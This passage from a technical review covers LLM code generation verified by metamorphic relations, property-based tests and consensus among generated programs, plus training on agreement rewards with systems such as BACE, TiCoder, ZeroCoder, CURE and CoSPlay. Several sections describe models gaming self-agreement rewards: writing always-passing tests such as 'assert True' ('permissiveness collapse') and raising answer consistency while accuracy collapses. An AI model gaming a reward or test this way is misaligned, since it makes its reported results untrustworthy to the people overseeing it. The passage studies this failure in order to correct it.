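The program that adds all the values sorts the two lists in opposite directions, so it fails. It would fail on any such pair, because changing one value by one always switches the total between odd and even. Each list needs at least two different values, or its sort direction isn't visible. A correct expected output for a random longer list exposes the same program only about half the time. The relation can still miss other mistakes. LLaDA's program, which adds the right two values but reverses the rule, sorts both lists in ascending order and passes.

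Whoever writes this relation must already know that the middle values don't count. A model that mistakenly counts them would more naturally write the opposite relation, that changing any value by one must reverse the order, which the wrong program passes and a correct one fails.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that models may produce metamorphic relations that sound plausible but are invalid, incomplete or ambiguous. Writing relations by hand used to limit metamorphic testing, but according to the survey, checking generated ones may now limit it instead. The survey recommends having experts review the generated relations, or testing them against specifications and existing test suites.

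In a few fields, mathematics can prove that a relation is valid. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) argues that this is true of optimisation, in which a program looks for the best solution under given constraints. For instance, if a program finds the cheapest mix of ingredients for an animal feed, raising the price of one ingredient can never lower the minimum cost. A program that violates this relation is wrong. But a program that omits the requirement for enough protein still satisfies it, because the relation holds with or without that requirement.

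### Properties that models write for real software

Naziri and colleagues measured how well models write property-based tests for ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the machine-learning library PyTorch. They compared two tools. Proptest-AI prompts a model to write properties and tests from a feature's documentation. Agentic-PBT has a coding agent read the code and documentation, write and run tests, and revise those whose failures it judges to be false alarms.

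The researchers ran both tools on 30 features of each program, using Claude Opus 5 as the model, and examined a random sample of the failures by hand.

| Tool | Distinct failures | Real faults in a sample of 30 | 95% interval for the share of real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-PBT | 627 | 9 | 17–48% |
| Proptest-AI | 1,298 | 4 | 5–30% |

Most failures were therefore false alarms, often because the test required behavior that the documentation doesn't guarantee. The intervals overlap too much to show that Agentic-PBT is more accurate. In an earlier evaluation on Python libraries, the developers of Agentic-PBT judged 28 of 50 sampled alarms to be real. That sample came from the 80% of alarms that a model had ranked highest, so the two rates aren't comparable.

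The tests still found many real bugs. The researchers filed 180 bug reports from Agentic-PBT's tests. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected three, and the rest await a response.

One bug was in cronie, a program that runs jobs at scheduled times. Its manual says that `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day from Sunday, so a job should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared the model's results with the times that cronie's listing tool printed. For a period starting on a Sunday, the tool also listed midnight on Monday. Nothing crashed, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would have missed the bug.

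The researchers compared crashes on the two compilers. Two specialised fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes, and Agentic-PBT found 4 others. Most of the bugs that Agentic-PBT found across the ten programs were wrong results rather than crashes.

In 78% of Agentic-PBT's tests, the property came from the project's documentation. The projects supplied both the documentation and the code, and a model wrote only the tests. If the model misread the documentation, its tests would usually fail on correct code, and someone could investigate the false alarm. The study doesn't measure what happens when one model writes both the program and the property from the same description.

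### Worked examples as anchors

Many tasks come with a few worked examples, whose expected outputs the task's author chose. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) uses these examples as anchors, which are tests that the system always keeps and treats as correct while a model repeatedly rewrites the programs and the other tests.

BACE starts with 10 programs and 20 generated tests, and gives each a 20% chance of being right. Over ten generations, it runs the programs on the tests, updates these probabilities, and has the model revise either the programs or the tests. The model may repair a program that failed a test, combine two programs, or write a test that distinguishes two programs. BACE then returns the program most likely to be right.

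The updates use odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If *b* is the current probability that a test is valid, passing it multiplies a program's odds by

[*b* + α(1 − *b*)] / [β*b* + γ(1 − *b*)],

and failing it multiplies them by

(1 − α)(1 − *b*) / [(1 − β)*b* + (1 − γ)(1 − *b*)].

Here α is the chance that a correct program passes an invalid test, β the chance that a wrong program passes a valid one, and γ the chance that a wrong program passes an invalid one. Silva and Perera set these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 for generated tests. For anchors, *b* is 1, β is 0.2, and α and γ are 0. The table gives the resulting multipliers without a learning rate, which can make each step smaller.

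| Test | Program passes | Program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5 | 0 |
| New generated test (*b* = 0.2) | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| Generated test that has gained credibility (*b* = 0.9) | 4.4 | 0.11 |

Failing a single anchor rules a program out, while the result of a new generated test has little effect on the program's credibility. The programs' results raise or lower the credibility of tests in a similar way. If a program that failed an anchor passes a generated test, the odds that the test is correct fall by a fifth.

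Only the last of the four `sort_array` examples would rule out a program that misreads the task and adds all the values. Without that example, the program would pass all three remaining anchors, and its odds of being right would rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 5³, or about 31. BACE would then assign it a 97% probability of being right. Setting β = 0.2 assumes that a wrong program passes each example only one time in five, but the misreading gives the right answer on all three. Generated tests that follow the same misreading would then gain credibility from programs that share it.

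Silva and Perera argue that a wrong program is unlikely to pass both the anchors and the most credible tests, since a program can be wrong in more ways than it can be right. CodeT relies on the same argument, which fails when many programs misread the task in the same way.

The evaluation of BACE used 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, each with one to three worked examples. One baseline, AgentCoder, treats generated tests as correct and repairs its program until it passes them. CodeSIM writes no tests and has the model reason through the examples instead. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

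| Method | GPT-5-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no tests | 45.0% | 57.5% | 11.3% |
| AgentCoder | 57.5% | 52.1% | 11.3% |
| CodeSIM | 64.2% | 67.5% | 24.2% |
| BACE | 66.7% | 72.5% | 29.6% |

With GPT-OSS-120B, AgentCoder did worse than using no tests. Silva and Perera attribute this to faulty tests that made the model damage correct programs. BACE did best with every model, but its lead over CodeSIM with GPT-5-mini was only two problems out of 80, less than the variation between runs.

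On the 37 hard problems, GPT-OSS-120B solved 41.4% when only the anchors guided the revisions and 49.6% with the full method. Generated tests therefore added about eight points, or three problems. No version kept the generated tests but dropped the anchors, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the anchors contributed. SEP provides better evidence on that point, since it lost about four points on each benchmark when it ran without the worked examples.

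When two programs have passed and failed the same tests, BACE has the model write a script that searches for an input on which their outputs differ. BACE then adds both outputs to the tests as competing expected outputs, and Silva and Perera expect the updates to eliminate the wrong output. But if both programs pass the anchors, the outcome depends on which output the model's other programs and tests support.

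### Asking the user

The person who set the task could settle that question by looking at the two outputs. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced a system for asking, called TiCoder, and evaluated it with simulated users. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes the procedure in more detail:

1. A model writes several programs and several tests for the task.
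2. TiCoder runs the programs on the tests, ranks the tests, and shows the user the one at the top.
3. The user says whether the test matches what they want, contradicts it, or uses an input that the task doesn't allow.
4. TiCoder removes programs and tests that conflict with the answer and ranks the rest.

For `sort_array`, the user might see the input `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]` with the ascending list as its expected output and reject that output. This rejection would remove every program that adds all the values. The third possible answer would suit an input such as `[-5,1,2]`, where correct programs may differ.

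*Intent Formalization* (2026) explains that TiCoder gives priority to inputs on which the programs disagree. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the elements that two lists share. If both lists contain the number 1 twice, some programs may return it once and others twice. The request is ambiguous on this point, and one answer from the user resolves it.

*Intent Formalization* also reports a controlled study in which 15 professional developers judged the correctness of generated code accurately about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and found the work less demanding. The study was small, and because it used benchmark tasks, the developers were presumably judging the code against someone else's intentions. People who request code for their own use should find the questions easier. The tests that a user approves can then serve as regression tests in which a person has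 confirmed each expected output.

When a misreading of the task is common, generating more programs makes a vote more likely to choose it. But more programs also make a useful question more likely, because a single program that follows the right reading is enough to create a disagreement to ask about. If 90% of a model's programs follow the misreading, the chance that at least one follows the right reading is 65% with ten programs and 99.5% with 50. If 99.9% follow the misreading, the chance is less than 10% even with 100 programs.

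If every program shares the misreading, their outputs won't differ because of it, so the tool won't ask the user about it. The tool could still show the user an ordinary input and ask for the right output. One version of TiCoder lets the user supply that output. For `sort_array`, the user's answer for a single random list of reasonable length would expose the misreading about half the time.

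## Training models on the results of their own tests

CodeT and similar methods choose among programs without changing the model that wrote them, so a wrong choice affects only one task. When agreement is used as a training reward, a wrong choice also makes the model more likely to write similar programs.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for a task, each program receives a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded programs more likely. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each reward with the others for the same task:

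advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

A program becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for `sort_array`. Six wrongly add every value, and two correctly add only the first and last. Programs in the largest agreeing group get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each incorrect program an advantage of +0.58 and each correct one −1.73. After many such updates, the model will almost always misread the task. If all eight programs had added every value, their rewards would have been equal and the task would have had no effect on training.

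If six of the eight had been right, the same rewards would have trained the model to read the task correctly. An agreement reward pushes the model towards whichever reading it already follows most often. Training can therefore turn frequent misreadings into near-certain ones. This increases *m*, the share of tasks that the model misreads nearly every time, and so lowers the limit of 1 − *m* on what agreement can establish.

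When the model also writes the tests, it can make them agree with its code even more easily, by writing tests that every program passes, such as `assert True`. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) calls the drift towards such tests "permissiveness collapse".

### When agreement rises and accuracy does not

The effect is easiest to see in mathematics, where a model can be rewarded for giving its most common final answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that after a period of improvement, the reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. The model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster than it did in training with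 the true answers, but accuracy didn't improve with it. The risk is greatest on difficult problems, because the most common answer is wrong far more often there, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries the same kind of reward on programs. A model reads a LiveCodeBench problem and proposes inputs without expected outputs. It then writes several programs, and each program's score is the share of inputs on which it returns the most common output.

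Among programs that returned the most common output on every input, 44.2% of Qwen3-4B's and 51.9% of Qwen3-8B's still failed the benchmark's hidden tests. That was better than the models' programs overall, only about a quarter of which were correct. Low agreement was a much more reliable sign of failure, as more than 91% of programs that matched the most common output on at most half of the inputs failed.

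The researchers therefore compared three ways of using the score. The first uses it as an ordinary GRPO reward. The second, NSR, only penalises programs with low scores. The third, ERPO, is their own method. It ignores the half of the programs with the highest agreement and mostly makes the rest less likely. It also limits how random the model's output can become. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

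| Training | Qwen3-4B, one attempt | Qwen3-4B, 16 attempts | Qwen3-8B, one attempt | Qwen3-8B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |
| Rewarding agreement | 27.8% | 30.9% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| Penalising low agreement (NSR) | 25.7% | 39.4% | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% | 35.1% | 50.9% |
| Rewarding correct results on public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% | 32.1% | 37.1% |

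Rewarding agreement slightly raised the success rate with one attempt but lowered it with 16. An invented example with 100 tasks shows how both can happen. The model writes a correct program 80% of the time on 60 of the tasks, 20% of the time on another 20, and never on the last 20. A single attempt succeeds 52% of the time on average, and 16 attempts include a correct program on 79% of the tasks. If the wrong programs for each task agree with one another, and training makes the model always write what it used to write most often, both figures become 60%. The model now always succeeds on the first group of tasks but never on the second, where it used to succeed sometimes.

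NSR improved results when the model had 16 attempts but hardly changed them when it had one. Its repeated penalties made the model's output much more random, so the programs became more varied but no more reliable. ERPO's limit on randomness prevents this. ERPO also avoids reinforcing a wrong majority but, as Xu and colleagues recognise, a correct program still gets a low score when most of the others share a mistake. In the `sort_array` example, the two correct programs would score in the lower half, so ERPO would make the model less likely to write them. ERPO works well on average because most programs with low agreement are wrong.

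### How ZeroCoder trains a coder and a tester

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both coder and tester, without reference solutions or tests. At each step, the model writes eight programs and eight sets of assertions for a problem. Running the programs against the assertions gives a pass/fail table, from which a selector picks a consensus set. The researchers tried MaxPass, CodeT and two settings of B4, the Bayesian score, as selectors. Each step updates only one role, alternating between the two.

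Before training, ZeroCoder removes problems that would teach the model little. It builds a pass/fail table for each problem and computes the table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows. A table of all failures has rank 0, and a table of all passes has rank 1. ZeroCoder keeps a problem only if the rank is at least 2, which excludes tables whose rows are all the same. Of 5,000 training problems from APPS, between 990 and 1,396 met this condition, depending on the model. For about half of the problems, no program passed any test.

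This filter can also keep training from reinforcing a shared misreading. If all the programs and tests for `sort_array` followed the same misreading and had no other mistakes, the table would contain only passes and ZeroCoder would drop the problem, leaving the misreading uncorrected. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) also drops problems when every program behaves identically, and describes some of these as cases of "Consistent Failure". But a single program with an additional bug that makes it pass some tests and fail others raises the rank of ZeroCoder's table to 2. The problem then stays in the training set, and the programs that follow the misreading without other mistakes will probably form the consensus.

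A program's reward is 1 if it belongs to the consensus set and 0 otherwise. For tests, ZeroCoder draws one program at random from the consensus set and makes mutants of it, which are copies with small artificial edits. The tester's reward is

*a* + λ*q* + *f*,

where *a* is 1 if the drawn program passes the test and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is the share of mutants that fail the test, and *f* is −1 if the test can't run and 0 otherwise. `assert True` earns 1, because the drawn program passes it but so do all the mutants.

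The weight λ changes during training. At step *k* of *K*,

λ = 1.25 − 0.25 cos(π*k*/*K*),

which rises smoothly from 1.0 to 1.5. A test that the drawn program passes and that catches 60% of its mutants earns 1.6 at the beginning and 1.9 at the end. Fan and colleagues wanted the tester to learn to write valid tests first and more discriminating ones later.

Taken literally, the formula would also give a reward of λ for `assert False`, which every mutant fails. The reported results suggest that the software prevents this, presumably by crediting a test only if the original program passes it. On LiveCodeBench, 82.5% of the smallest untrained model's tests failed on the reference program. Such tests would usually fail on the mutants too, yet the model's mutation score, which has the same form as *q*, was only 3.0%.

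Mutants make tests more precise, but only about the behaviour of the program that was mutated. If the drawn `sort_array` program adds every value, one mutant might reverse the rule for odd and even sums. A test that expects the ascending list for `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]` would catch that mutant and earn a higher reward. The correct test, which expects the descending list, would get *a* = 0, so the tester would learn to check for the wrong behaviour more precisely.

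### Selector drift and ten labelled problems

The selectors rely on fixed assumptions about how reliable programs and tests are, but training changes that reliability. At several points in training, Fan and colleagues measured what share of the programs selected for 300 training problems failed the official tests. With the fixed selectors, this share fluctuated and sometimes increased over time. They call this selector drift.

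Dynamic B4 is meant to correct the drift using ten labelled problems, each with a trusted solution and trusted tests. Before every training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these ten problems. B4 then chooses a program under each of 80 combinations of its two settings, α and β, and ZeroCoder uses the combination that most often leads to a correct program. This process takes 2% of the training time.

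A success rate measured on ten problems can take only eleven values, so many of the 80 combinations must tie. Even so, ten problems worked about as well as 50 or 100. The labels adjust only two numbers, which apply to every problem, so they can show that wrong programs now pass wrong tests more often in general, but not which tasks the model misreads.

The table shows the average share of problems solved across MBPP, LiveCodeBench, CodeForces and the three levels of APPS. A program counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's own tests. Ranges cover the four fixed selectors.

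| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| Coder only, tests written in advance | 17.1% | 29.6% | 31.1% |
| Coder only, new tests at each step | 16.6% | 30.3% | 32.9% |
| ZeroCoder, no labels | 18.8–20.2% | 33.5–34.6% | 35.1–39.8% |
| ZeroCoder, ten labelled problems, fixed selector | 18.8–19.7% | 32.5–33.8% | 35.0–37.4% |
| ZeroCoder, ten labelled problems, Dynamic B4 | 21.1% | 35.8% | 42.2% |
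| Trusted solutions and tests for all problems | 21.6% | 35.4% | 43.2% |

Without labels, ZeroCoder improved on the untrained model in all 12 combinations of model and selector. For the 7B model, the largest gain was 5.1 points, which the paper reports as a 14.5% relative improvement. Dynamic B4 raised the gain to 7.5 points.

In the fifth row, the ten labelled problems were used only to supply correct rewards during training. This made little difference, and the result was sometimes worse with them. With one B4 setting, the 7B model scored 39.8% without the labels and 37.1% with them. Differences of two or three points between training runs may therefore be due to chance. Dynamic B4 beat every fixed selector on all three models, which is stronger evidence in its favour.

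Fan and colleagues attribute the poor results of training only the coder to tests that didn't improve along with it. That may be right, but those two systems also rewarded a program only if it passed every test, so a single wrong test would deny the reward to every correct program. ZeroCoder's selectors can tolerate some wrong tests, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

When the tester was not rewarded for catching mutants, the 7B model's score with Dynamic B4 fell from 42.2% to 35.3%, hardly better than with no training. Before training, the 7B model's tests on LiveCodeBench were right 84.4% of the time but caught only 6.2% of mutants. In three of the four runs without labels, they caught 19% to 20% of mutants, but accuracy fell to between 68% and 75%. With CodeT as the selector, accuracy rose to 91.3% and the tests caught 15.2% of mutants.

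### What comes from outside the model

Other systems differ from ZeroCoder mainly in where correct answers come from. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, which also trains one model to write both code and tests. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves programs and tests while the model works on a task, with no training. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on tasks the model itself invents.

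| System | Task descriptions | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroCoder | APPS problems | None |
| ZeroCoder with Dynamic B4 | APPS problems | Solutions and tests for ten problems |
| CURE | 4,500 contest problems | Trusted tests for every problem |
| CoSPlay | The task it is working on | None |
| Absolute Zero | None | The interpreter's outputs for programs the model wrote |

Even without labels, ZeroCoder receives more information than the table suggests. Its instructions to the coder mention sample inputs, which are common in contest-style descriptions. The rewards don't use these samples, but the model can still use them to avoid some misreadings of the problem.

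CURE's paper correctly says that the method works without "any ground-truth code", but it relies on ground-truth tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction: "No ground-truth code does not mean no reference supervision". The coder's reward is the number of ground-truth tests that a program passes. Programs that pass all of these tests count as right, and the rest count as wrong. A generated test that every right program passes earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. If any right program fails the generated test, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

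Trusted tests can correct a misreading if they distinguish it from the right reading. Suppose six of eight `sort_array` programs misread the task and add every value. Those six programs will fail the tests, so the coder's reward favours the other two. A generated test based on the same misreading loses six points, because the two correct programs fail it and the six wrong ones pass.

CURE raised the one-attempt solve rate of Qwen2.5's 7B and 14B models by an average of 5.3 points across five benchmarks, and the accuracy of their tests by 37.8 points. Wang and colleagues then used a smaller CURE-trained model to write tests for training another model, and got gains comparable to those from trusted tests. This second stage needed no labels, although the smaller model had already been trained on thousands of them.

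Nunez and Najafirad's system, CoVer, shows what trusted tests add. It rewards a generated test for how much its results reveal about which programs are right, measured as mutual information. On this measure, a test that all the right programs pass and all the wrong ones fail scores the same as a test with the opposite results. To tell them apart, CoVer compares the results with the share of trusted tests that each program passes, and rewards the generated test only if better programs pass it more often. CoVer improved average success by 5.8 points for a 7B model and 7.1 points for a 14B model.

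### Improving programs and tests without training

CoSPlay keeps 16 programs and 16 tests for each task. To get an expected output, the model works out the answer four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three answers agree. It then repeats four steps for up to five rounds:

1. Replace programs that fail every test.
2. Replace the test that the fewest programs pass, not counting tests that none pass.
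3. Take the test that the most programs pass, not counting tests that all pass, and have the model repair the programs that fail it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or every program fails.

At the end, CoSPlay picks a program that passes the most tests. If several tie, it runs them on new inputs and chooses from the largest group with matching outputs.

The second step is meant to break what Hu and colleagues call "spurious coupling", in which a wrong test agrees with a few wrong programs. It can't help when most of the programs are wrong. Suppose 12 of the 16 `sort_array` programs add every value and the other four are correct, with no other mistakes. Only four programs pass a correct test that distinguishes the two readings, while 12 pass a test that follows the misreading. CoSPlay therefore replaces the correct test in step 2. In step 3, it gives the model the mistaken test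 and prompts it to repair the four correct programs.

On four benchmarks, CoSPlay raised the share of problems Qwen2.5-7B solved with its chosen program from 22.1% to 33.2%, about the same as CURE's 32.9%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%. Stronger models gained less. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 65.7% to 68.2% overall, although it rose from 39.3% to 50.0% on CodeForces.

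Better tests didn't always lead to correct programs. On CodeForces, 85.0% of the 7B model's final tests were correct, but only 16.8% of the chosen programs were. Often there was no correct program to choose, as in more than half of the pass/fail tables in Cai's second archive, which came from CoSPlay.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that CoSPlay can fail when a model is too weak for a task, because wrong tests then dominate the table. MaxPass fails under the same condition. Its failure is more likely when the programs and tests share a misreading of the task, because this helps wrong programs pass wrong tests.

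### Asking what a program outputs

Absolute Zero avoids wrong expected outputs by training the model on tasks about what a given program returns. The model proposes a program *p* and an input *i*, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output *o* = *p*(*i*). The task is valid if the program runs without errors, uses no forbidden packages and returns the same output twice. The model then has to predict *o* from *p* and *i*, or find an input that produces *o*. The expected output can't be wrong because it is defined as whatever the program returns.

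The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct solution. When it proposes a task, it gets 1 minus its average success rate on that task, or 0 if it always succeeds or always fails. This steers it towards proposing tasks that are difficult but possible.

Suppose the proposed program is the `sort_array` that adds every value, and the input is `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]`. The correct prediction of the program's output is the ascending list. Learning to make such predictions makes a model better at tracing code, but the task includes no description of the intended behavior that the model could misread. When a model can see faulty code, tracing is also how it copies the fault into a test.

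A third kind of task does include a description. The model takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a message describing what the program does. It then has to reconstruct the program from the message and half of the input-output pairs. The other half serve as hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on the message. The model could write that the program adds only the first and last values when it adds all of them, and the task would still be valid. To pass the hidden tests, the model would then have to follow the examples and ignore the message.

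The training nevertheless improved results on benchmarks that people wrote. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 80.5% to 83.5% on HumanEval+, from 69.3% to 69.6% on MBPP+ and from 19.9% to 31.7% on LiveCodeBench. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.8 points on LiveCodeBench and 3.8 on MBPP+ but lost 1.9 on HumanEval+. Both models improved most on LiveCodeBench, whose contest problems are usually harder to solve than to understand. This is consistent with the models getting better at reasoning about code rather than at reading descriptions, though they also started with more room to improve on that benchmark.

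### Average gains and misread tasks

ZeroCoder's results are the best evidence that agreement contains useful information. Its rewards came only from the model's own programs and tests, and independent tests measured the improvement. If the consensus sets had been no better than random choices, improvement in all 12 combinations would have been surprising. A run with shuffled rewards would have ruled out other effects of training, much as Liang and colleagues' placebo did for execution feedback. The two systems that trained only the coder partly serve this purpose, since they used the same algorithm and did worse than no training.

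The average gain doesn't show what happened on tasks that the model usually misreads. Training with Dynamic B4 scored nearly as well as training with trusted tests for every problem, but both can leave a consistent misreading uncorrected. When all eight of the coder's programs for a task are wrong, trusted tests give them all the same reward, so the coder learns nothing about the task from them. Similar scores therefore don't establish that few of Dynamic B4's rewards were badly wrong. When one or two of the eight programs are right, trusted tests reward those, while an agreement reward will usually go to the others.

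No study of these systems appears to have tracked how often wrong programs agree with wrong tests during training. Fan and colleagues come closest by tracking how many selected programs are wrong, but those include programs that passed correct tests because the inputs were too easy. Wang and colleagues measured the rate at which wrong programs pass wrong tests, but report only one figure for each reward they tried. The rate was 9.1% with CURE's reward and 14.7% with a simpler reward for any test that all the correct programs passed. Neither measure separates misreadings from ordinary bugs.

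To find out, researchers could collect tasks that a model misreads in most of its attempts before training, then count the misreadings again after training. The ten labelled problems in Dynamic B4 are too few for this. If a model misreads 5% of tasks, a random sample of ten will include none of those tasks 60% of the time.
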